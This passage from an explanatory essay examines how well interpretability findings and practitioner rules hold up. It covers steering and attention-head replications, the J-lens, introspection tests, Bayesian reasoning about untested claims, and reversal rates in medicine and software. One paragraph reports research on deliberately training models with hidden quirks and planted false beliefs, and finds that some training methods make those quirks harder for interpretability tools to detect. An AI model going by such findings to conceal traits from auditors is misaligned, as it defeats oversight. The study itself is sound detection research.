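The replicators then tested whether changing the important heads changes the answer. In GPT-2, they multiplied two heads' attention to the false word by five, which makes these heads suppress the word more strongly. In Llama-3.1-8B, they boosted the two heads that most favoured the fact and, separately, switched off the head that most favoured the false word. Both had only a mild effect.

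| Model and prompt | Factual answers before | Factual answers after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, original prompt | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-2 small, "Review" in place of "Redefine" | 2% | 31% |
| GPT-2 small, second sentence turned into a question | 50% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original prompt | 15% | 22% |

Model size probably doesn't explain the weak result on Llama, which is only slightly larger than Pythia. Llama's heads may be less specialised, or the method for finding them may have missed the important ones. The replicators chose the heads with the logit lens, which they note may be unreliable on some models.

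Asking GPT-2 a question ("What company developed iPhone?") helped about as much as changing its heads. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed somewhat, but the model probably copies less when it can't just finish a repeated sentence. The GPT-2 percentages in the table, including the 94%, leave out answers that were neither the fact nor the false word. With the question format, changing the heads produced about 1,400 such answers, so only 64% of all prompts got the correct answer. This fits the original view that the heads suppress copying and don't help the model recall the fact.

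The original prompts also contained a shortcut, because more than half were about cars or computers and the product names often included the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". After the change to the heads, factual answers outnumbered false ones in only three subject areas: cars, computers, and the internet and telecoms. For other subjects, GPT-2 still mostly copied the false word.

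The original finding is therefore supported within limits. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, specialised heads determine whether the model recalls a fact or copies from the prompt, at least on prompts of this form. The broader rule that boosting a couple of heads makes a model rely on its own knowledge fails on Llama, and on GPT-2 when the subject is films or law.

### Carrying a finding to another model

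Two models can share a mechanism in some respects and not in others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five such respects: the relevant parts may do the same job, emerge at the same point in training, be at a similar depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or have similar weights.

Trott tested two of these, timing and depth, on attention heads that look at the previous token. The score of a head on a sentence of n tokens is

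R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that token i pays to the token before it. In a four-token sentence with shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the head scores 2.4/3 = 0.8.

The test used four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each size that differed only in their random seed. In all four sizes, these heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. The heads' positions were less consistent, especially between models of different sizes.

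Trott's evidence is a reason to expect rules about position, such as "steer at 75% depth", to transfer poorly, even between similar models. The best layers for steering did differ between Llama and Qwen models. But Trott's evidence comes from very small models and one simple type of head, and the results for position changed with a different way of scoring the heads.

Findings can also depend on how researchers trained the model they studied. To test interpretability methods, researchers often train a model to have a hidden quirk and then check whether a method can reveal it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made 61 such models from two small open models, using seven training procedures. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted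 the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

Even so, the success of four methods, including steering and the logit lens, varied widely with the training procedure. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training data than when they added them afterwards, which is the usual practice. Quirks were generally even harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model.

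High success rates on earlier test models may partly reflect how easy those models were to read. The published figures can't be corrected for this, because the ranking of the training procedures changed with the quirk, the method and the underlying model.

### Whether other AI research is more reliable

Christopher Potts of Stanford University, who worked on *AXBENCH*, thinks people who study model internals worry about methods and minor setbacks more than anyone else in AI, but he doesn't accept that their field is in worse shape than the others. When reports suggested that some breakthroughs in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, came from contaminated data, researchers in that area carried on without declaring a crisis. If he is right, the number of critical audits partly reflects how closely interpretability researchers examine their own work.

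An audit of model releases suggests that weak evidence is common elsewhere too. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) randomly sampled 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 28 of them, the developers presented some part of the architecture or training as new, for a total of 73 claims. Only 19 of the claims came with a controlled comparison between models trained with and without the new part, using the same model size, data and number of training tokens. Another 20 came with a comparison that also changed other things, and 34 had no comparison.

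Developers reported more than one training run for only four of the 40 models, all in reports from before 2024. For 22 models, they copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports, where the test conditions may have differed.

Language models did all the coding for this audit, and no person has checked it. The two main coders agreed moderately well on the type of comparison (kappa 0.67), and a third model settled their disagreements. Türkoğlu stresses that an untested claim may still be true. But when earlier researchers tried many proposed changes to the transformer in one shared codebase, most didn't improve performance, so a reader shouldn't assume that an untested change helps.

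These figures don't show whether interpretability is more or less reliable than model development, because the audits measured different things. Repeating a steering experiment can take minutes, while repeating a full training run costs as much as the original. Developers can still test new parts on a smaller scale or say that they haven't tested them. For one model, OLMoE, the developers ran a controlled comparison for each of their four claims.

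Practitioners often rely on models' technical reports to explain why the models behave differently. Someone who blames poor steering on an unusual feature of a model's architecture can usually confirm from the report that the feature exists, but will seldom find an experiment that isolates its effect on ordinary performance, let alone on steering.

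## What follows when the literature says nothing?

Finding no published test of a rule should usually make a reader only slightly less confident in it. A negative result from a good test is much stronger evidence against the rule, but one from a weak test can be even weaker evidence than finding no test.

### Four kinds of silence

Literature silence means that a search finds no published test of a claim. It can arise in four ways. Perhaps nobody has tested the claim, or someone tested it and shelved the result. A test may also exist under a name the searcher didn't try, or inside a company that hasn't released it. Both this division and the suggestions in the table are the author's own.

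| Kind of silence | Where a searcher can look for signs of it |
|---|---|
| Nobody tested the rule | Researchers on the topic, who may know of no attempt |
| Someone shelved the result | Abandoned code, forum comments, remarks like "we also tried" in appendices |
| A test exists under another name | Citations to and from related papers, neighbouring fields, older work |
| A company kept the test internal | Reports on its models, talks by staff, accounts by former employees |

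A search may find nothing because the test was published under another name, because it was run but never published, or because nobody ran it. A searcher can resolve the first case alone by finding the test. The other two are harder to tell apart, since both return no results and people who abandoned a project may not answer questions about it. No outsider can rule out an unreleased test at a company, so "no test found" is a more accurate record than "nobody has tested this".

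Mitra tried several numbers of contrast pairs before recommending 50 to 100, but published the recommendation without the scores. The scores may still exist, so it might be possible to get them by emailing Mitra.

A company may publish nothing on a question because it never ran the test. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes a former OpenAI employee who described the company's review of papers as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. He said that researchers avoid projects they don't expect to get cleared. An outsider can't tell whether such a company withheld a result or never ran the test.

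### How far to change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form, it is

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | rule is true) / P(evidence | rule is false)

A belief of 50% corresponds to odds of 1 to 1. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

Suppose a rule has a 50% chance of being true before the literature is searched. Suppose also that a true rule has a 30% chance of a published confirmation, a false one has a 10% chance of a published refutation, and no misleading results appear. The probability of finding nothing is then 70% if the rule is true and 90% if it is false. Finding nothing therefore changes the odds that the rule is true from 1 to 0.7/0.9 = 0.78, which lowers its probability from 50% to 0.78/1.78, or about 44%.

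Now suppose someone tests the rule and finds no effect. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the test would find no effect 20% of the time if the rule is true and 95% of the time if it is false. Starting from even odds, the odds that the rule is true become 0.2/0.95 = 0.21, and belief in the rule falls to about 17%.

Most of that difference disappears if the test is weak:

| Evidence | Probability if the rule is true | Probability if it is false | Belief afterwards |
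|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 70% | 90% | 44% |
| Negative result, 80% power | 20% | 95% | 17% |
| Negative result, 50% power | 50% | 95% | 34% |
| Negative result, 20% power | 80% | 95% | 46% |

At 20% power, the negative result is weaker evidence than silence was in the first example. A test with few prompts or a badly chosen layer can easily have power that low.

How much silence should lower belief in a rule depends on how likely researchers were to test it. The 30% and 10% in the example could arise if researchers test 40% of such rules and publish three quarters of the confirmations and a quarter of the refutations. If they tested only 4% of the rules, silence would leave the belief just under 50%. If they tested all of them, it would fall to 25%. Silence therefore counts more against a popular rule that anyone could check in an afternoon than against a rule about an obscure setting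 in one library, where it means almost nothing.

### Publication bias

In these examples, silence counts against a rule because researchers publish confirmations more readily than refutations. Publication bias can also favor refutations, since debunking a famous rule may attract more readers than confirming it. If the 30% and 10% are swapped, silence raises belief in the rule to 56%.

Publication bias also weakens published confirmations. With the 80% and 5% figures above, one positive result from a single test raises a 50% belief to 94%. But suppose 20 groups test the rule separately and only the first confirmation is published. If the rule is false, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If it is true, a confirmation is almost certain. The same paper then raises the belief only to 61%, and its readers cannot know about the other 19 groups.

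Researchers have little reason to write up the missing results. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that checking other people's work takes time and money but brings little prestige compared with a new paper. Companies can also bias what gets published. A former OpenAI researcher told the publication Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. This is one person's account of one company, and companies sometimes publish unwelcome findings, as Google DeepMind did with its negative results on sparse autoencoders.

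### The J-lens on GPT-2

Forums make it easier to publish a negative result, but readers still have to work out what it refutes. In 2026, a self-described beginner posted a test of the Jacobian lens (J-lens) on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, two small models from 2019.

The J-lens lists the words that an activation tends to make a model say. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic as a correction to the logit lens. The logit lens, which treats an early activation as the final one, goes wrong when a model uses different directions for the same concept at different depths. The J-lens first translates the activation with a matrix J:

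J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

reading = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

Each entry of J gives the average effect that a small change in one number of the activation h has on one number of the final activation, at the same token or a later one. The remaining computation is the model's usual final step. Replacing J with the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, gives the logit lens.

For example, suppose that (1, 0) means "Mars" at the final layer and (0, 1) means "the". Suppose also that increasing the second number at an early layer usually increases the first number at the final layer by the same amount. J then turns an early (0, 1) into (1, 0), so the J-lens reads "Mars" where the logit lens reads "the".

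On 60 prompts, the replicator first measured how highly each lens ranked the token GPT-2 was about to predict. The J-lens ranked it lower than the other lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and the two were practically tied at the remaining layer. Fitting J on 150 texts instead of 30 made no real difference. Leaving out the first tokens of each text improved the J-lens's ranks at early layers by a factor of up to 20, but they were still worse than the other lens's at every layer.

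When the replicator kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in J, the J-lens did beat the logit lens at 7 of the 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top choice was always one of the same nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. It had scored well by guessing common tokens. If the replicator hadn't checked the top choices, the post would have reported a false positive.

The main result, that the J-lens did worse at predicting GPT-2's next token, is no surprise. Gurnee and colleagues had already found it to be the worst of three lenses at predicting Claude Sonnet 4.5's next token, which they called "a feature rather than a defect". They claim that the J-lens reveals concepts the model uses to reach an answer but doesn't output. On a question whose answer was "red", it showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, while the logit lens gave meaningless fragments at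 the earlier depths. The J-lens should do worse at next-token prediction whether or not this claim is true, so the GPT-2 result is barely evidence either way.

A second measure tests the claim more directly. Because J includes effects on later tokens, the replicator also checked the five tokens after the next one, and the J-lens did worse than the logit lens there too. On GPT-2 small, it gave those tokens probabilities thousands of times lower. But a correct reading can include words that never appear in the text. When Claude counted to five, the J-lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

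The post therefore refutes the idea that the J-lens predicts GPT-2's output better. It leaves open whether the lens can find unspoken concepts in GPT-2, and whether such a small model has many to find. Gurnee and colleagues also list the effect of model size as an open question. A better test would use questions that GPT-2 can answer and that have a known intermediate step, since a lens can't reveal a step the model never takes.

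Neel Nanda ran tests of this kind on a larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and reported them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had invited the commentary, but Nanda works for a competitor and built his own version of the lens. He considers the core claims replicated. His tests with several languages and with misspelled words succeeded, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed.

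On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer directly worked better. This left open whether the model had used the intermediate step, and Nanda suspects his questions were too easy. He thinks the failures on poetry and arithmetic could be due to his own errors or to a weaker model. If Qwen can't do the arithmetic without writing out the steps, the failed arithmetic test isn't evidence about whether the lens works.

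### Introspection in Llama-3.1-405B

The other forum replication of 2026 tested the right claim but covered few cases. In the original experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added concept vectors to Claude models' activations and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought and named the concept before its own text could give the concept away, and stayed coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength.

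An independent researcher repeated this on Llama-3.1-405B, an open model that Meta had also trained as an assistant. The main experiment injected two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at layer 84 of 126, using five injection strengths, two versions of the prompt and 20 trials of each combination, for a total of 400 trials. None met the strict standard, and the model raised no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. At low strengths it wrote normally and didn't mention the concept, while at high strengths it named the concept but repeated words like "caps" until the text made no sense. There were also no successes in a finer search over strengths or in shorter runs at layers 70, 90 and 100.

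The number of trials was large enough to detect a success rate like Claude's. If the true rate at one setting were 20%, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance would be 36%.

Testing only two concepts is a bigger weakness. If Llama could introspect on only about a quarter of all concepts, two chosen at random would both fail with 56% probability (0.75²), however many times the researcher repeated them. Assuming the test never gives a false positive, two failures would lower a researcher's confidence that Llama can introspect from 50% to only 36%. If Llama could introspect on half of all concepts, that confidence would fall to 20%.

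To fit the model on rented hardware, the researcher also stored its numbers at reduced precision (8 bits each). This may have changed the activations enough to hide the effect, which would lower the test's power further.

The replication is good evidence that Llama doesn't match Claude's rate on these two concepts in this set-up. It also counts against the claim that any sufficiently large model trained as an assistant can introspect by this standard, although Anthropic hasn't disclosed how large Opus is. The researcher tentatively concludes that the ability comes from Anthropic's training. That is possible, but a failure on one other model can't show which of the many differences between the models is responsible.

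Weaker forms of introspection also remain possible. Lederman and Mahowald, also in 2026, found that large open models could detect that something was wrong without identifying the concept. Vogel, who wrote the repeng library, and her colleagues found that signs of detection inside a Qwen model mostly faded before the output. A strict test of the models' answers would miss both effects.

### Tests that a search misses

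A 2023 dispute shows how easily a reader can mistake a failed search for a gap in the literature. Researchers had posted a method for steering GPT-2-XL by adding vectors to its activations, and a critic complained that the post barely discussed earlier work. He had looked for *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, a 2022 paper about adding differences between models' weights, and assumed it was missing until he found it in a footnote many minutes later. He had also mistaken a line break for the end of the related-work section, so he thought the post cited only two earlier works instead of 14. A forum moderator noted that readers can't search for the address behind a link.

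A machine-learning researcher argued that people had long controlled models by changing activations or weights, especially in image models, and that the post misled readers by calling its technique new. He accepted that it cited most of the relevant branches of research. The post's lead author replied that the method was very different from task arithmetic because it needed no fine-tuning, and a supporter added that it used far less data and computation. The critic reasonably asked whether it also performed worse. The supporter agreed that a direct comparison would be worthwhile, but nobody in the discussion could point to one, so the question that mattered most to a user remained unanswered.

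Such gaps were common because two communities studied the insides of language models separately. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces one to academic natural language processing and the other to AI safety. Until mid-2023, the safety community mostly shared its work on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, and some members opposed publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many academics didn't know this work existed. Safety researchers, in turn, often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022 and reinvented older methods. A popular guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had used it on neural networks in 2020.

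Academic and forum researchers had begun to share speakers and conferences by 2024, but their earlier separation still affects literature searches. A forum search for "steering vectors" will miss academic tests from before 2021, and conference proceedings leave out results that were only posted on forums.

Critics quoted by Transformer think this insularity does wider damage, because a small group of people who fund, employ and befriend one another can mistake agreement for evidence. Defenders reply that formal publication is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likens to three years in other fields. Peer review is also a poor safeguard when overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do the reviewing. Forums do offer fast, detailed criticism, as in the GPT-2-XL discussion. But a correction in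 a comment thread rarely appears in search results next to the claim it corrects.

A record of a failed search needs a date, because even a careful technical reader can miss existing work, and new work may appear later. The developer of *JLence*, a reproduction of the J-lens experiments on small Qwen and Gemma models, wrote that no public code was available and rebuilt the method from its description. Gurnee and colleagues link to an open-source version in their paper. Either they released it later or the developer didn't find it.

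### Recording negative results

Lan and colleagues propose "continuous reviewing", in which researchers keep refining a published study with results that don't fit into papers of their own. These include negative results, replications, half-finished experiments and criticisms of a single graph. One of their examples is a forum comment reporting a retest of a well-known account of how GPT-2 small identifies which person a sentence refers to. With a stricter method, the proposed mechanism recovered only a fraction of the original effect, but a reader of the original paper would have no reason to look for that comment.

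They want a shared platform to hold such results. Each claim could have its own page, with links to the experiments for and against it and to the assumptions it depends on. If an assumption proved false, everyone following the claim would get a warning. Contributors would build a public portfolio of reviews and replications, which might count towards a job application. The platform would complement formal peer review, and any scores it gave claims would be suggestions for people to check.

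Lan and colleagues argue that a steering method needs an audit even if it seems to work, because somebody has to define "works" and check that the benchmark resembles real use. They also promise minimal guidelines that anyone can challenge, in response to the fear that standards will stifle a young field. Because their platform has no users yet, they can't answer the objection that busy researchers may not contribute. Journals for negative results and sites for replications already exist, so a new place to post won't be enough unless researchers value the credit it offers.

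The proposal would help most with shelved results and tests described under unfamiliar names, which a claim page could collect in one place. It would help little with tests run inside companies. It also wouldn't by itself let a searcher distinguish a rule that nobody has tested from one whose testers didn't report their results. Researchers would also have to announce tests before running them, so that a searcher who found a planned test with no result after a year would know whom to ask.

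## How often do practitioner beliefs survive testing in other fields?

In medicine, between about 13% and 40% of tests of established practices have overturned the practice, depending on which journals the reviewers searched. In software engineering, one study found clear support for 1 of 5 common beliefs and another for 2 of 10. No comparable count seems to exist for rules about language model internals. None of the counts from medicine or software engineering used a random sample of beliefs, so they are only a rough guide to how many rules about language model internals are wrong.

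A reader who finds no test of a practitioner belief needs an estimate of how often such beliefs survive testing, because Bayes' rule requires a prior probability. The worked examples in the previous section assumed 50%.

### Medicine

In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) read all 2,044 original articles that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested a practice that doctors already used. The reviewers counted a result as a reversal if the practice proved no better than a lesser treatment. They found that 146 articles (40.2%) reversed the practice, 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed it, and the other 79 were inconclusive.

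Two later reviews found lower rates of reversal. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered more journals but only randomised trials, and excluded any reversal that a systematic review had refuted. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* did the same for cancer journals. The last two percentages in the table are each review's number of reversals divided by its number of trials of established practices.

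| Review | Period | Tests of established practices | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 2001–2010 | 363 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | 2009–2018 | 495 | 13% |

The check against systematic reviews removed only 19 of 415 reversals, so it explains little of the gap between the first two rows. The choice of journal may explain more, since in Herrera-Perez and colleagues' data, reversals made up 8.6% of all original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* but 4.3% in the *Lancet*.

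Testing has clearly reversed some practitioner beliefs. Stroke guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots developed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't, and the stockings caused more side effects.

Other results are less conclusive. In one trial that offered women yearly mammograms from about age 40, deaths from breast cancer were 17% lower than in the comparison group, with a margin of error from 34% lower to 4% higher. The reviewers counted this as a reversal because the difference wasn't statistically significant, although a worthwhile benefit remained possible. Systematic reviews confirmed only 209 of the 396 final reversals. For the rest, reviews were inconclusive or didn't exist.

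These counts also leave out every practice that nobody had tested. *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) distinguishes unproven practices from contradicted ones, much as the verdicts used for steering rules do.

### Software engineering

Programmers' beliefs spread mainly through experience and conversation, so they resemble folklore about language models more closely than medical practices do. For *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering* (2016), Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird surveyed 564 software professionals at Microsoft about what had shaped their strongest opinions. Personal experience ranked first, followed by colleagues and then managers or mentors. Research papers ranked second to last, ahead of "other".

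The researchers then checked one belief, that geographically scattered teams write buggier code, against the records of two large projects. People working on one project, an operating system, tended to agree with it, while people working on the other, a web service, tended to disagree. In both projects, location made almost no difference to the number of bug fixes a file needed after the researchers accounted for the file's size, how often it changed, and how many people worked on it.

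The operating system team may still have been reporting what it saw. An earlier Microsoft study found 15% more defects in software components built across several buildings, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the number of developers. Someone working on such a component would notice the extra bugs but couldn't tell whether they came from the separate buildings or the number of developers.

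Two other studies tested whole lists of beliefs. Shrikanth and Menzies (2019), in *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction*, took ten beliefs about which code tends to contain bugs from a survey of 395 practitioners and compared them with the histories of 37 open-source projects. They found strong support for two beliefs, that large changes are risky and that files are risky when their main owners wrote little of the code. Only 30% of the practitioners held the second belief. The most popular belief, held by 76%, was that files with a complicated change history tend to be buggy, but the evidence for it was weak. Across all ten, popularity and support had a rank correlation of about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few beliefs.

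The count of two out of ten depends heavily on the researchers' cut-off. They scored each belief by its typical correlation with later bugs and called 0.6 or more strong support. Four beliefs would pass at 0.5, and all ten would pass at 0.4, which the researchers called weak support. These correlations also overstate the support, because the researchers left out software releases where the correlation wasn't statistically significant. The study therefore gives the other eight beliefs weak or inconsistent support, but doesn't refute them.

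*Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues, 2020) tested five older beliefs on data from 1,356 developers who had all written the same ten programs. It found support only for "quality entails productivity". Experience made little difference. Developers with at least three years of experience had a median of six defects, while the others had a median of five.

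But a belief can fail such a test because of how the researchers turned it into a testable hypothesis. One of the five was that "individual developer performance varies considerably". The researchers tested whether developers who wrote code faster also made more mistakes, found no relationship, and counted the belief as unsupported. Developers could differ greatly in speed and still produce that result. Even without this problem, five beliefs are too few for a useful rate. If they had been a random sample, one success in five would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 72%.

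### A practice that outlived its explanation

Machine learning has its own history of folklore, and its best-known case shows why a rule and the reason people give for it need separate tests. Batch normalisation is a step that many image-recognition networks apply between layers. For each number x that a layer computes, it takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the batch of examples being processed, and rescales:

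x̂ = (x − μ) / σ

If three examples give the values 2, 4 and 6, the rescaled values are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The network then applies a learned scale and shift. Networks with this step train faster and more reliably, and by 2018 most deep learning models used it.

Ioffe and Szegedy, who introduced batch normalisation in 2015, attributed its success to reducing "internal covariate shift". As the early layers learn, their outputs change, so later layers have to keep adapting to new inputs. Normalisation was supposed to keep those inputs stable. This explanation became standard, although critics cited in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) pointed out that nobody had rigorously shown that this was why the method worked.

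Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalisation helps by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. They trained three versions of an image classifier: one without normalisation, one with it, and one with normalisation followed by random noise whose mean and spread changed at every step. If stable inputs were the reason for the benefit, the noise should have removed it. Instead, the noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary normalised one and much better than the one without normalisation, even though its layers received the least stable inputs of the three. The same noise stopped the network without normalisation from training at all.

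So the practice survived although its explanation failed. Santurkar and colleagues proposed that normalisation makes the training problem smoother, meaning that the best direction for improving the weights changes less between steps and training can safely use larger steps. They measured this smoothing and proved that it occurs under certain conditions. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another account, in which normalisation makes some networks behave as if they had fewer layers early in training.

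A rule about model internals can also work in practice when the explanation given for it fails. For example, adding a vector often steers a model as intended, but the linearity of the residual stream doesn't explain why. Anyone who counts surviving beliefs has to decide whether such a case is one success, one failure, or one of each.

### Improvements that did not carry over

Published improvements can also fail when somebody else tries them. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, all reimplemented in one codebase and tested under the same training settings. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mainly small changes (such as a different activation function), changes that made the model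 larger or slower, or changes originally developed in that same codebase.

To check whether their own work was at fault, the researchers asked the inventors of 12 of the changes to review the new code, and all six who replied said it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, but none matched the standard transformer. They think the most likely explanation is that the original gains depended on details of the original set-up.

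In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes on models with 1.2 billion parameters. Only two beat the baseline after a correction for multiple comparisons. One of these then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

The conclusion in the paper's title may be too harsh. The researchers also successfully trained seven promising changes at the larger size, 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Six of them had not passed the corrected test at the smaller size. Each model had only one training run at the larger size, so an unusually weak baseline run could explain all seven gains, but small real gains are at least as plausible. The researchers also used the same training settings for every change, which disadvantages any method that needs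 its own.

Both studies measure how well inventors' claims hold up, not how well practitioners' beliefs do. Narang and colleagues began by asking why practitioners had adopted so few of the proposed changes, and their results suggest that practitioners were right to ignore most of them.

### Why these rates do not transfer directly

Researchers choose which beliefs to test, and their choice can greatly distort the measured failure rate. Suppose practitioners hold 100 beliefs, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. Researchers are more suspicious of the wrong ones, so they test 10 of those and only 10 of the correct ones. Half of the tested beliefs then fail, although only a fifth of all the beliefs are wrong. If researchers instead preferred famous beliefs that had already survived years of use, the measured failure rate could be too low.

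The software studies all selected their beliefs in similar ways. Devanbu and colleagues checked the claim about scattered teams because two projects disagreed about it. Shrikanth and colleagues used the most cited beliefs that their data could address. Shrikanth and Menzies tested only 10 of the 15 available beliefs, partly because matching beliefs to data could require long and obscure explanations. In the medical journal that Prasad and colleagues reviewed, 77% of the articles on new practices found them better than standard care, about twice the share of articles on old practices that reaffirmed them. This difference probably comes more from which trials researchers run and journals accept than from any general superiority of new ideas.

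Publication bias can add to the problem by favouring surprising reversals. Devanbu and colleagues warn that surprising results are also more likely to be wrong, since they contradict what people had reason to expect.

Vague rules distort the count differently because they are hard to refute. A field with precise rules may therefore have a lower survival rate than a field with vague ones, even if the precise rules are better advice.

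Rules may also become outdated at different speeds. In 51% of the open-source projects, support for the belief about file owners weakened as the project aged, and it strengthened in only 2%. Language models change faster than most software projects, so a rule that was right for the models of 2024 may fail a test in 2026.

Given these differences, starting with 30%, 50% or 70% confidence in an untested rule about model internals is defensible. Starting with 95% is harder to reconcile with the evidence from other fields.

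### A design for an honest rate

To measure a meaningful survival rate, researchers would have to list the rules before testing any of them. Software engineering doesn't yet have such a list. In *Folklore in Software Engineering*, Enoiu, Malm and Gay (2026) collected 15 examples to help define "folklore", but they searched informally and call the result illustrative. For model internals, a team could fix a set of sources in advance, such as the default settings of every steering library above a certain number of downloads and every practical guide published in a given year. Two people would extract the rules separately, keep the original wording and merge duplicates.

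The team would then draw rules at random. The margin of error on the survival rate p from n sampled rules is roughly

2 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

If every rule is equally likely to be drawn, the sample estimates what share of rules is sound, with a 95% margin of error of at most 14 percentage points for 50 rules and 7 for 200. Estimating how often practitioners follow bad advice would require giving widely used rules more weight.

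Before running any tests, the team would turn each rule into a testable claim, as with the 75% rule. The rule's author could check the translation, as the inventors did for Narang and colleagues. This would avoid measuring something other than the claim, as the test of developer performance did. The team would also commit to publishing every result.

Even good tests make errors, and the rate needs correcting for them. Suppose each test confirms 80% of sound rules and, by mistake, 5% of unsound ones. If a share s of the rules is sound, then

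share confirmed = 0.8·s + 0.05·(1 − s)

If s is 60%, the tests would confirm only 50% of the rules. Solving for s recovers the true figure, (0.50 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.60.

Some of the sampled rules will be too vague to test. Vagueness is one of the main faults of folklore, and dropping these rules silently would hide it, so the team should report the survival rate both for the testable rules and for the whole sample. If 15 of 50 rules were untestable and 21 of the other 35 passed, the two rates would be 60% and 42%.

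## When may safety engineering rely on knowledge that nobody has written down?

Safety engineers can reasonably use unwritten know-how to decide what to try first, and to add a safeguard when waiting would be dangerous. They shouldn't count it as evidence that the safeguard works, because nobody outside the team can check it. This restriction is easy to meet for steering and probing. Most of that know-how seems to be unwritten only because nobody bothered to write it down, and a team with access to the model can usually test it.

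### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down or cannot write down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a friend's face among thousands but can't explain how they do it.

Another of Polanyi's examples is cycling. A cyclist who begins to tip over steers towards the side of the fall, and the turn brings the bicycle upright again. The radius of turn that balances a given lean is roughly

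r = v² / (g · tan θ)

where v is the speed, θ the angle of lean and g the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²). For a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 10.5 metres at a speed of 3 metres per second and 42 metres at 6. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None succeeded from written sources alone. Every laboratory that built a working laser had been in contact with people who had already built one. Advice from a go-between who had never built one wasn't enough, and even contact with a successful builder didn't guarantee success.

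Collins described one of the missing details in Physics Today's *Q&A*. The laser needed a heavy capacitor, which people working from a circuit diagram naturally stood on the bench. That made the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work, because a long lead has high inductance, so it resists sudden changes in current. Visitors to a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode. Once somebody has noticed that the lead's length matters, they can pass it on in one sentence.

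A later case took much longer to resolve. Russian physicists had measured the quality factor of sapphire, which reflects how long a crystal keeps vibrating. Western laboratories repeated the measurement only after years of effort, about two decades after the Russians. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) stresses how much personal contact and trust between the scientists mattered. He also suggests that experimenters add a little information to their reports, such as how hard a measurement was to get right, so that readers know how long to keep trying before they doubt the result.

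In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge by the reason it stays unwritten:

| Kind | Why it is unwritten | Example |
|---|---|---|
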